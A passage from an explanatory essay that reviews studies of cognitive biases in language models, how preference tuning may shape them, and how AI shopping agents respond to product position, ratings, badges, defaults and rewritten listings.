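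The raters' error is being inconsistent between the two versions, since recommending the trip isn't an error in itself. When the same raters see the $125 calculator, they favour staying, again 70 to 30, so the gap between the versions is 40 points. If the model is evenly split before tuning, its gap afterwards is 69 points with a weight of 0.5 and 21 points with a weight of 2. RLHF could therefore give a bias to a model that had none and still leave it less biased than people are.

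### Where the argument can fail

Raters probably see few purchase decisions, since they mostly compare things like explanations, drafts and code. The reward model would therefore have to generalize from scoring that material to scoring purchases, and it is hard to predict what would carry over.

When raters do see a purchase decision, they see a written answer, often with reasons. An answer pointing out that the drive saves $5 in both versions could persuade raters who would have driven only for the cheap calculator. If 70% preferred that answer, training would strengthen the unbiased choice by the same arithmetic. Raters' errors can also cancel out. If raters are too generous with a price after seeing a high number and too strict after seeing a low one, the average score may change little, unless the reward model learns to connect the number with the answer.

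The amount of amplification depends on the penalty and on any other training the developers use. For example, Bini and colleagues note that Anthropic combined RLHF with Constitutional AI, which trains the model to follow written principles.

If the ratings are biased, though, the rest of the argument seems to hold. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who chose the biased answer to bias questions three times out of four, trained a reward model on these choices, and used it to tune Mistral 7B. The model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before tuning and 1.8% afterwards. If every wrong answer was the biased one, a penalty weight of about 0.3 in the formula above would produce a drop of that size. When the ratings were split evenly between biased and unbiased answers, the tuned model answered 47.9% correctly. Bias questions would be a small part of real feedback data, and because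 the raters were simulated, the experiment can't measure how biased real raters are.

### Stronger biases after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned ones on three biases. In the test for the decoy effect, models chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties with different prices and quality ratings, with and without a third option that was worse than one of the others.

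The certainty effect is a preference for sure things that is inconsistent with a person's other choices. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second.

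Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion sounds true. The researchers measured it by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones.

Each score is the share of target answers in the biased version of the questions minus the share in the control version. A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

| Bias | GPT-3 base | GPT-3 instruction-tuned | GPT-3 with RLHF too | T5 base | T5 instruction-tuned | Mistral base | Mistral instruction-tuned |
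|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

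T5 and Mistral give the cleanest evidence on instruction tuning, because it is the only known difference between their tuned and untuned versions. Nine of their ten bias scores rose with tuning, although two of the rises weren't statistically significant. The exception was T5's score for the decoy effect. The tuned T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it do so more often.

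The base models may not have been free of bias. Base GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option in the decoy questions, whatever it was, and a decoy can't influence a model that ignores the products. Base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's 0.29, when the prompt included a few unrelated questions to show the format. For Mistral, tuning may only have taught the model to answer the question. The other base models' scores stayed low with the same help, so this can't be the whole explanation.

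Comparing the two tuned GPT-3 models is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of RLHF. The model with RLHF had higher scores on all five measures, and its certainty score was nearly three times as high. But OpenAI hasn't published full details of how it trained the two models, so they may differ in other ways. In a later comparison, GPT-4, which also went through RLHF, had a weaker certainty effect than the GPT-3 model with RLHF (0.20 versus 0.43) but a much stronger decoy effect for the more expensive product (0.38 versus 0.00).

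### Less sensitive to wording, more sensitive to typos

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, a study of survey questions. In surveys, people tend to agree with a statement in a question, and they may answer differently if it contains "forbid" instead of "not allow". The researchers tested five such effects, along with three kinds of misspelling that don't change people's answers. They used 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each of nine models.

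In a comparison of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat at three sizes each, the chat models, which had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, were generally less likely to change their answers in response to wording changes that sway people, but more sensitive to misspellings. In 29 settings, a misspelling significantly affected both the base model and its chat version. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of those settings, and 81% larger on average.

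The chat models were therefore less human-like without being more stable overall. If this carries over to shopping, misspellings in a listing could affect an agent's choice more than clever wording does. But the questions were about politics, family and technology, and the answers had no consequences.

The two studies may not conflict, because they test different abilities. A model could learn to agree with statements just from predicting text, in which case tuning might weaken the habit. But a model has to compare prices and ratings to fall for a decoy, and base GPT-3 evidently wasn't doing that.

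### Chat tuning and doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. They tested it on moral dilemmas, but a shopping agent with a similar preference might leave its user on an expensive phone contract.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports figures for four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models also leaned towards answering "no". Asking about not doing something, instead of doing it, changed answers by an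 average of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes how researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version tuned for chat, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

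This result supports the idea that chat tuning can create biases, but it doesn't fit very well with the simple argument that raters pass on their own. Centaur, which had learned from people's choices, didn't strongly show either bias. In the dilemmas about helping others, people had no preference for inaction that a reward model could have copied. Raters and developers might instead have rewarded cautious advice, whatever they would have done themselves. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the biases come from efforts to make models behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. Chat tuning includes several stages, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

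The yes-no figures also need careful interpretation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 moral dilemmas, separately varying the question's direction, the order of the options and the answer words. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models looked unbiased when Huang only flipped the question, but the fuller test showed a bias toward one verdict. An agent that has to approve or reject a purchase with one word could have either kind of bias.

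### What the base model contributes

If tuning data were the main source of bias, two different base models should show similar biases after training on the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by tuning OLMo 7B and T5 11B separately on Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks, and on Tulu 2, which contains conversations between users and assistants. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and then measured 32 biases.

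The original tuned versions of the two models had already gone in different directions:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

After the swap, most of the OLMo models kept OLMo's direction on the certainty effect and on valid arguments, and most of the T5 models kept T5's. The researchers then used each model's 32 scores to measure the distances between models. On average, models built on different base models were 12% further apart than models built on the same one, while models tuned on different data were only 4% further apart than models tuned on the same data.

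They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that tuning brings them out and adjusts them. This fits the earlier result that Mistral showed the certainty effect without tuning once the format was clear. It also fits Hayes and colleagues' finding that Gemma 7B, a base model, already favoured past winners when its prompt compared them.

"Mainly" is a relative claim, because a 12% separation is not large. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect may not come from their training text alone. The researchers adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of retraining the whole models, which could limit how much tuning changes a model. To check this, they looked at versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned, and these also grouped by base model. None of the researchers' own training runs used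 RLHF.

The random seed also affected the biases. Some were close to zero in one run and much stronger in another, although the training data were identical. Most of the comparisons in *Instructed to Bias* used one tuned version of each model, so a few of the differences it found could be due to chance.

### Bini and colleagues' conjecture

Newer and larger models give more human-like answers to preference questions. Bini and colleagues tentatively attribute this to RLHF, but size alone might explain part of it. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Haiku and Opus belong to the same generation, so if Anthropic gave them similar feedback training, the difference between them is more likely to come from size.

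The conjecture also has to explain why the same models became more rational about beliefs, since human feedback presumably covered both. Perhaps raters notice a wrong probability, or can look up the right one, but have no such check on an answer about taste or risk. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that beliefs improved because more data and computing power help a model find statistical truths.

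### Training on mathematics

Training for mathematical reasoning seems to push models towards maximising payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between options such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. It presented three such pairs as both wins and losses, in both orders, and with different requests for an explanation.

The commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlations for four conversational models were below 0.5. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14, and no commercial model came close to matching them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most human-like, with a correlation of 0.42.

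According to the study, the reasoning models were also largely insensitive to gain and loss frames, but its test differs from the framing tests described earlier because winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes. The study counts an agent as consistent if it reverses its choice when wins become losses, as a payoff maximiser would. A cautious person might prefer a certain 3,500 to an 80% chance of winning 5,000, and also prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Those choices can fit a single utility function, but the study would score them as highly sensitive to framing. Its result shows that reasoning models are close to risk-neutral, which is weaker evidence that they ignore wording.

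When the prompt listed past payouts instead of stating probabilities, all the commercial models moved away from maximising payoffs. The shift was usually moderate in reasoning models and large in conversational ones. An agent that judges sellers by past orders similarly relies on past outcomes instead of stated probabilities.

The study also tested saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. The model first learned from example answers. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally through reinforcement learning. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. For instance, the researchers fitted a parameter for how decisively the conversational 7B model chose the option it valued more. This parameter rose only slightly after DPO, from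 309 to 320 for gains and from 130 to 142 for losses.

The reasoning and conversational versions already differed after the first stage. The conversational version started from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so further training on example answers may have undone some of its payoff-maximising behaviour.

The DPO comparison comes closer to testing preference training than the studies of finished models do, and it showed almost no effect. This is evidence against a large effect of preference training in general, but only weak evidence about human raters, because DPO differs from RLHF with a reward model and developers of open models often use preferences that other AI models generated. The study's three pairs of gambles also couldn't reveal a decoy effect or relative thinking.

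### Thinking before answering

A model can also become more rational without further training if it reasons before it answers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models complied more often with four axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, when their thinking mode was on. In this mode, the small model Qwen3 4B followed expected payoffs closely, treating a stated 10% chance as about 10%, valuing each extra dollar about equally, and showing little loss aversion.

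The thinking models still almost always preferred known odds to unknown ones, even though the prompt gave no reason to expect a worse result from the unknown odds. They also showed a reversed endowment effect. People usually ask more for an item they own than they would pay to get it, but the models asked less.

The researchers also found that reasoning could make a model easier to sway with emotional prompts. Qwen3 never gambled when prompted to feel even mild fear, and it gambled more often when prompted to feel anger, even when the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure amount. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov found that neither reasoning nor larger size reliably reduced the effect of treat and staple cues on purchases. Both findings are reasons not to assume that reasoning reduces biases in general.

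Developers can also train for economic behaviour directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) found that standard agents cooperated too much in economic games and responded too little to incentives. The researchers calculated the best strategies for particular preferences, including pure self-interest, and fine-tuned agents on those strategies, which moved the agents towards the chosen preferences. So fine-tuning can make an agent more or less rational, depending on the examples.

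### Giving biased ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues propose to keep RLHF but make it less trusting. They add a number $\beta$ to the reward model's formula for how reliably a rater picks the better answer:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))\big)$$

With $\beta = 0$, the rater might as well toss a coin. Developers normally use one value for every rating, which treats mistakes as random noise. Horter and colleagues instead set it separately for each rating:

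$$\beta = \text{sigmoid}\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here $D$ is another language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rating, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls near $\theta$.

For example, if $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a suspect rating with $D = 0.8$ gets a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and a trusted one with $D = 0.2$ gets about 0.95. When the two answers start with equal scores, each rating changes the gap between them in proportion to its $\beta$. Three of the suspect ratings have a combined $\beta$ of about 0.14, so a single trusted rating that favors the other answer outweighs them.

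When simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four, the model trained with the method was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary RLHF with the same raters. When they preferred it five times out of six, the model trained with the method was still right 53.5% of the time. Accuracy on a separate truthfulness test barely changed.

Success depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge was more than 85% accurate, and the tuned model improved on ordinary RLHF by more than 80 percentage points on each. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most 1 point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct types it consistently got backwards.

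Framing effects and relative thinking would be harder to catch than these results suggest, because the judge looks at one rating at a time. Recommending the drive for a $15 calculator is a mistake only if the recommendation for the $125 one is different. The judge therefore can't detect the bias unless the answer gives a bad reason, such as "it's a third off". Showing the judge both versions might solve this, but ordinary feedback data rarely contain matched pairs.

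Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrules people's stated preferences. The paper *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that someone has to decide which biases a model should keep, since people's rules of thumb often work well. A rater who prefers a certain refund to a larger but uncertain one may just dislike risk, and a judge that treats this as a bias would remove a preference that many users share.

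### How to isolate the effect of RLHF

Model size had no consistent effect on bias in these studies. In *Instructed to Bias*, the 11-billion-parameter tuned T5 scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter version on three of the five measures and lower on the other two. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend from Llama 2 7B to 70B. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, larger open models were generally closer both to people and to the payoff maximiser. Comparing a small old model with a large new one is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of feedback, because size, training text and tuning all differ.

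A direct test would start from one instruction-tuned model and train four versions of it for the same number of steps:

| Version | Further training | What a comparison with the version trained on real ratings would show |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | RLHF with ratings from people | – |
| Shuffled ratings | RLHF on the same answers, with the winners chosen at random | Whether the ratings matter or any further training has the same effect |
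| Rule-based ratings | RLHF on the same answers, with a fixed rule that favours the larger net saving where money is at stake | Whether the cause is people's judgement or the method |
| Preferred answers only | Instruction tuning on the answers that people preferred | Whether the bias needs reinforcement learning at all |

Researchers would need several random seeds for each version of the model, and at least two model sizes to see whether scale changes the effect. They should also measure the raters' own biases by showing them both versions of a purchase question, some weeks apart. The final test would use unfamiliar products, so that a model can't recall a famous experiment, and would ask the two versions of each question in separate calls, so that it can't make its answers agree.

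If raters' biases are the cause, the model trained on real ratings should be more biased than the models trained on shuffled or rule-based ratings, and its bias should grow as the penalty weight falls. For the calculators, the gap between the two versions should grow from 40 points to 69 when the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, assuming the model starts out evenly split and the reward model learns the raters' split exactly. Retraining with every purchase decision removed from the ratings would show whether raters can pass on a shopping bias without judging purchases.

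## Agents that buy

An agent can now search several shops, compare prices and reviews, add up delivery costs, fill a basket and, with the user's permission, pay. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives the agent a payment token instead of the card number. The user confirms the seller, the items and the total before the agent pays. This protects against unapproved purchases, but the confirmation screen doesn't show the options the agent passed over.

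*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it with transactions. LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over Black Friday weekend. Some retailers, including Amazon, block AI agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

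### How much a cue should count

Shop pages are full of cues, such as ratings, badges, preselected options and product order. An agent that responds to a cue is biased only if it responds more or less strongly than the cue warrants.

Suppose two similar kettles cost $40 and $45, and the $45 one has a better rating. If a rating gap of that size means the better-rated kettle is worth $8 more to the user on average, the agent should pay the extra $5. If the better-rated kettle costs $60 instead, an agent that buys it is overreacting to a relevant cue. If the more expensive kettle's only advantage is that it comes first in a randomly ordered list, the cue is irrelevant and the agent should pay nothing extra.

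Real cues make it harder to tell bias from reasonable inference. Shops often put popular products first, so an agent that doesn't know the order is random could reasonably treat a product's position as weak evidence of popularity. A "best seller" label, if true, is evidence of popularity. The wording of a user's request, such as calling a purchase a treat, may also indicate what she wants.

### Seventeen models and thirty people

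*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports the largest test of such cues. The researchers built ABxLab, software that intercepts and edits each web page before the agent reads it. The agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and was told to add "the best product" to the cart. The products were in the same category, and they differed by at most 50% in price and 10 points out of 100 in rating.

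The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten nudges, each a single sentence under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each pair appeared three times per nudge, with the nudge on the first product, the second or neither, making a set of 1,500 trials. The researchers ran this set with 17 models on the original pairs, then on pairs with equal ratings, and then on those pairs with equal prices as well. Including some further tests, they ran more than 80,000 trials. They also recruited 30 people online, who each made 50 choices from the original pairs.

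The table gives the effects, in percentage points, for people and some of the models. An effect of 20 for price means roughly that the agent picked the cheaper product 60% of the time and the more expensive one 40%.

| Chooser (original pairs) | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
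| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 17 models | 4.7 | 48.2 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

When the ratings were equal, price affected most models' choices far more. GPT-5's price effect rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 30.2 to 93.2. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage, so the agents had been responding to the price itself. Nudges then became much stronger, with their effect rising to 53.3 points for GPT-5 and 62.1 for GPT-4o.

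The researchers suggest that agents follow a rough hierarchy, comparing ratings first, then prices, and relying on nudges if neither settles the choice. An agent that strictly followed this hierarchy would pay $60 for a product rated 92 even if one rated 91 cost $41.

The strongest nudge named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The next strongest was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". This changes the offer itself, so some response is justified, but it should depend on whether the user could use a second item. On the original pairs, the offer shifted choices by 42 points for consumables such as cheese and cookies, and by 37 points for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras. The shift for durable goods looks excessive, since few people need two identical mirrors.

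The agents also responded more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. In a separate test with a wide range of price gaps, agents were more likely to choose a product that was clearly cheaper, but a larger gap added little to that likelihood. An agent could give a $2 saving nearly the same weight as a $15 saving on the same product. This error differs from relative thinking, in which the percentage saved matters too much.

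### What happens when the user states a preference

In another test, the researchers added a sentence about the user to the prompts of six models. When the agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, nudges based on such recommendations lost nearly all their effect. Agents told that the user highly valued them followed the nudge almost every time, and price and rating hardly mattered. Sentences about a tight budget or a liking for well-rated products also largely determined what the agents chose.

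One sentence from the user can outweigh a seller's nudge, which is encouraging, but the agents treated the user's preference as a rule. Someone on a tight budget might still pay $2 more for a much better kettle.

### Are agents more biased than people?

The researchers conclude that the agents were more susceptible to bias than people on every dimension they measured, but the evidence is uneven. On the original pairs, nudges affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. The average order effect was about the same for models (4.7 points) and people (4.0 points).

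The human figures are also averages, so opposite biases can cancel out. If half of the participants had favoured the first product and half the second, the human order effect would be zero even though every person was biased. The same happens when models are averaged. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 88.8 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35.4, and these biases partly cancel out. Comparing a single model with a pooled group of people therefore makes the model look more biased. A particular user, though, is affected by the bias of the one model she relies on, even if another model leans the other way.

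The human sample is small. If all 1,500 human choices were independent, each human figure would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the true margin is wider because the same people and products recur. Sampling error could account for the difference between 9.9 and 14.8 points for nudges, but it probably explains little of the difference between 5 and 48 points for ratings.

A small effect isn't a sign of good judgement, because someone who clicks at random also scores zero on all four measures, and some participants may have paid little attention. The agents read only the page's text, without pictures, so they had less to judge by besides the price and the rating.

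The missing preferences are a more serious problem. ABxLab's main test asked the agent to pick the best product for a user it knew nothing about, so it had no right answer, unlike Zheng and colleagues' test, which gave the agent an exact rule. A lower price or a higher rating is a good reason to choose a product, and Llama 4 Maverick's 93-point preference for the cheaper of two equally rated products could be exactly what most users want. The response to ratings is easier to criticise, because ABxLab's researchers cite evidence that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly. In their example of an agent at work, a pair of headphones had a 70% rating from only two reviews.

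The order of the products is the clearest example of an irrelevant cue. It had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 models when the ratings were equal, whether or not the prices were too, but on only four when the products could differ in both rating and price. Most models therefore relied on order mainly when little else separated the products, which is also when a wrong choice harms the user least.

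The study shows that agents respond to ratings, and probably to prices, much more strongly than people do, but not that they are more biased in general. To test that, researchers would need to have people and agents buy for the same described user, and to collect enough choices from each person to measure individual biases.

### Putting a price on a badge

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated how much more of the user's money an agent would spend on a product because of a cue, which a response in percentage points doesn't show. They used a mock shop called ACES, which displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent chooses from a screenshot, and the prompt asks for something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines, they generated 500 pages with random positions,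 badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

They then fitted a standard choice model called a conditional logit. It gives each product $j$ on page $i$ a score

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \beta_{\text{tag}} \cdot t_{ij} + \beta_p \ln p_{ij} + \beta_r r_{ij} + \beta_n \ln n_{ij} + \theta_j$$

and a probability of being chosen

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

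$x_{ij}$ is the product's position, $t_{ij}$ its badges, $p_{ij}$ its price, $r_{ij}$ its rating and $n_{ij}$ its number of reviews. $\theta_j$ covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. Because the team set the cues at random, each $\beta$ measures the effect of a cue separately from the higher quality of the products that usually carry it.

The model also gives the price change that would offset each cue. If a cue adds $b$ to a product's score, multiplying the price by $e^{b/|\beta_p|}$ returns the score to its original value. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 and $\beta_p$ is −1.623, so the seller could multiply the price by $e^{0.754}$, or about 2.13, without losing any sales.

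| Possible price increase from | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By this measure, GPT-4.1 would pay $50 instead of $30 for a lamp rated a tenth of a star higher. Ratings deserve some weight, but so small a difference hardly seems worth $20. The "Overall Pick" badge also deserves some weight, since it is a platform's endorsement. It raised the chance of a sale from 10% to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance slightly, to between 8% and 9%. Responding to this label is different from steering users towards sponsored products, which is a conflict of interest.

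Column position also affected choices, but each model favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

These price equivalents depend on the choice model, which fits some choices badly. In a simpler test, Allouah and colleagues offered eight products that were identical except that one was 10% cheaper. The fitted model implies that GPT-4.1 would pick the cheaper one about 14% of the time, barely better than chance, but it did so 98.8% of the time. The estimates therefore describe trade-offs between products that differ in many ways, not between near-identical ones. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the trade-off more directly by varying the price against a cue within the same trial to find the point where an agent is equally likely to choose either option.

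Even in the simple test, agents sometimes failed to choose the better offer. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9.3% of the time and the older GPT-4o 25.8%. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. In some of these cases, the agent identified the better offer but rejected it on the grounds that the usual price was safer or that the difference was probably a display error. Missing a 1% discount costs the user almost nothing, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to reject a large discount.

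### New versions and new instructions

A change of model can shift demand even when the shop stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, and the release favoured those in the top row. After the switch, one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the most popular. Behaviour also drifted somewhat when the model name stayed the same. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a place in the top row was worth 17% of the price in August 2025 and 40% in late September. The other two models hardly changed.

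Allouah and colleagues then tried to remove the position effect with instructions. One prompt told the agent not to be influenced by position. Another added that the user was price sensitive. The team reports the results as coefficients, and the formula above converts them into money:

| Price increase that offsets the top row's advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
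| Original prompt | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 11% | 7% | −3% |

The team concludes that prompts don't eliminate position effects, which is true if the effects are measured by the coefficients. Measured in money, the sentence about price removed most of the problem, because an agent that gives much more weight to price will pay much less for anything else. The agents would also pay almost nothing for the "Overall Pick" badge. But the sentence also cuts what an agent will pay for a better rating, so it doesn't suit a user who would happily pay more for quality. For GPT-4.1, the value of an extra 0.1 stars fell from 64% of the price to 5%.

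Position also affected the agents' choices when they received the same products as a ranked text list instead of screenshots. Being first instead of last multiplied the odds of a sale by about 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 for GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was most likely to choose the product in third place. A shop's ranking would therefore still influence agents that receive its products through a data feed.

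### Defaults and suggestions

Following a nudge can be the right thing to do. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a game that people had already played. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes, which are worth different numbers of points. A table lists what each basket contains, but its cells are hidden. The player loses 2 points for each cell they reveal, so a careful player has to decide when to stop looking.

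In half of one set of games, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time when it was offered and 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it almost every time it was offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at around 90%.

The default was a good choice, though, because it was the basket with the most prizes in total and accepting it saved the cost of looking. When the default was offered, average earnings rose from 163 to 180 points for GPT-4o, from 143 to 180 for GPT-4o mini, and from 161 to 175 for people. The models that followed the default most closely earned at least as much as people, who followed it less.

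In some games, the prompt started by recommending a basket chosen at random and revealing its largest entry for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 62% to 99%. Every model earned significantly less than people in these games, at 137 to 159 points against 172. The models' readiness to follow hints had helped them when the default was informative, but it hurt them here because the suggestion was random. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't remove this tendency.

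*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models in a mock grocery store. Agents used a browser to buy six groceries, choosing between two products for each. In one condition, the shop had preselected one of the two products. In another, one was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high. The agents made 21,600 choices over 3,600 shopping trips. In each condition, half of the agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half saw it on the other, so if the nudge had no effect, the nudged product would be chosen 50% of the time.

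| Nudge | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The researchers describe the preselected option as a nudge that works on automatic thinking and the satisfaction label as one that works on reflection. On this account, reasoning makes agents less open to the first kind of influence but more open to the second, so it doesn't make them more robust overall.

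A more favourable reading is that reasoning helped the agents tell better evidence from worse. Preselection is weak evidence that a carton of milk is good. A satisfaction label is stronger evidence, and each product otherwise had only a picture and a short description. An agent with no other evidence of quality should follow the label nearly every time. The differences between models fit this reading fairly well. The three larger models followed the label more, and the default less, than the three smaller ones. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it.

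The 86% average still matters because most of these agents might keep a more expensive product, or a warranty the user doesn't need, if a shop preselects it. The experiment can't show how often they would, because its products were similar enough that keeping the default may not have made the user worse off. A test with a default that was clearly worse for the user would measure this.

### How sellers could profit

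A seller can change a listing and see what sells without understanding why an agent prefers one listing to another. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act as a seller's assistant, gave it access to the competitors' sales, and told it not to invent features. It rewrote the title of one randomly chosen product in each category, and the buying agents then shopped again.

The product's average market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Market share did not change significantly in three quarters of the cases, so the average gains came from a few large increases. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after it was given a new title that began "Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof". The same title added only about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

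Such a rewrite may not harm the buyer. The new title mostly put true information in a clearer order, and the researchers didn't check whether the desk pad was worse than the products it displaced. The seller's gain might also shrink once competitors rewrite their own titles. A seller whose product has a badge or a top position can exploit an agent more directly by charging the user more for the same product.

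### A simulated marketplace

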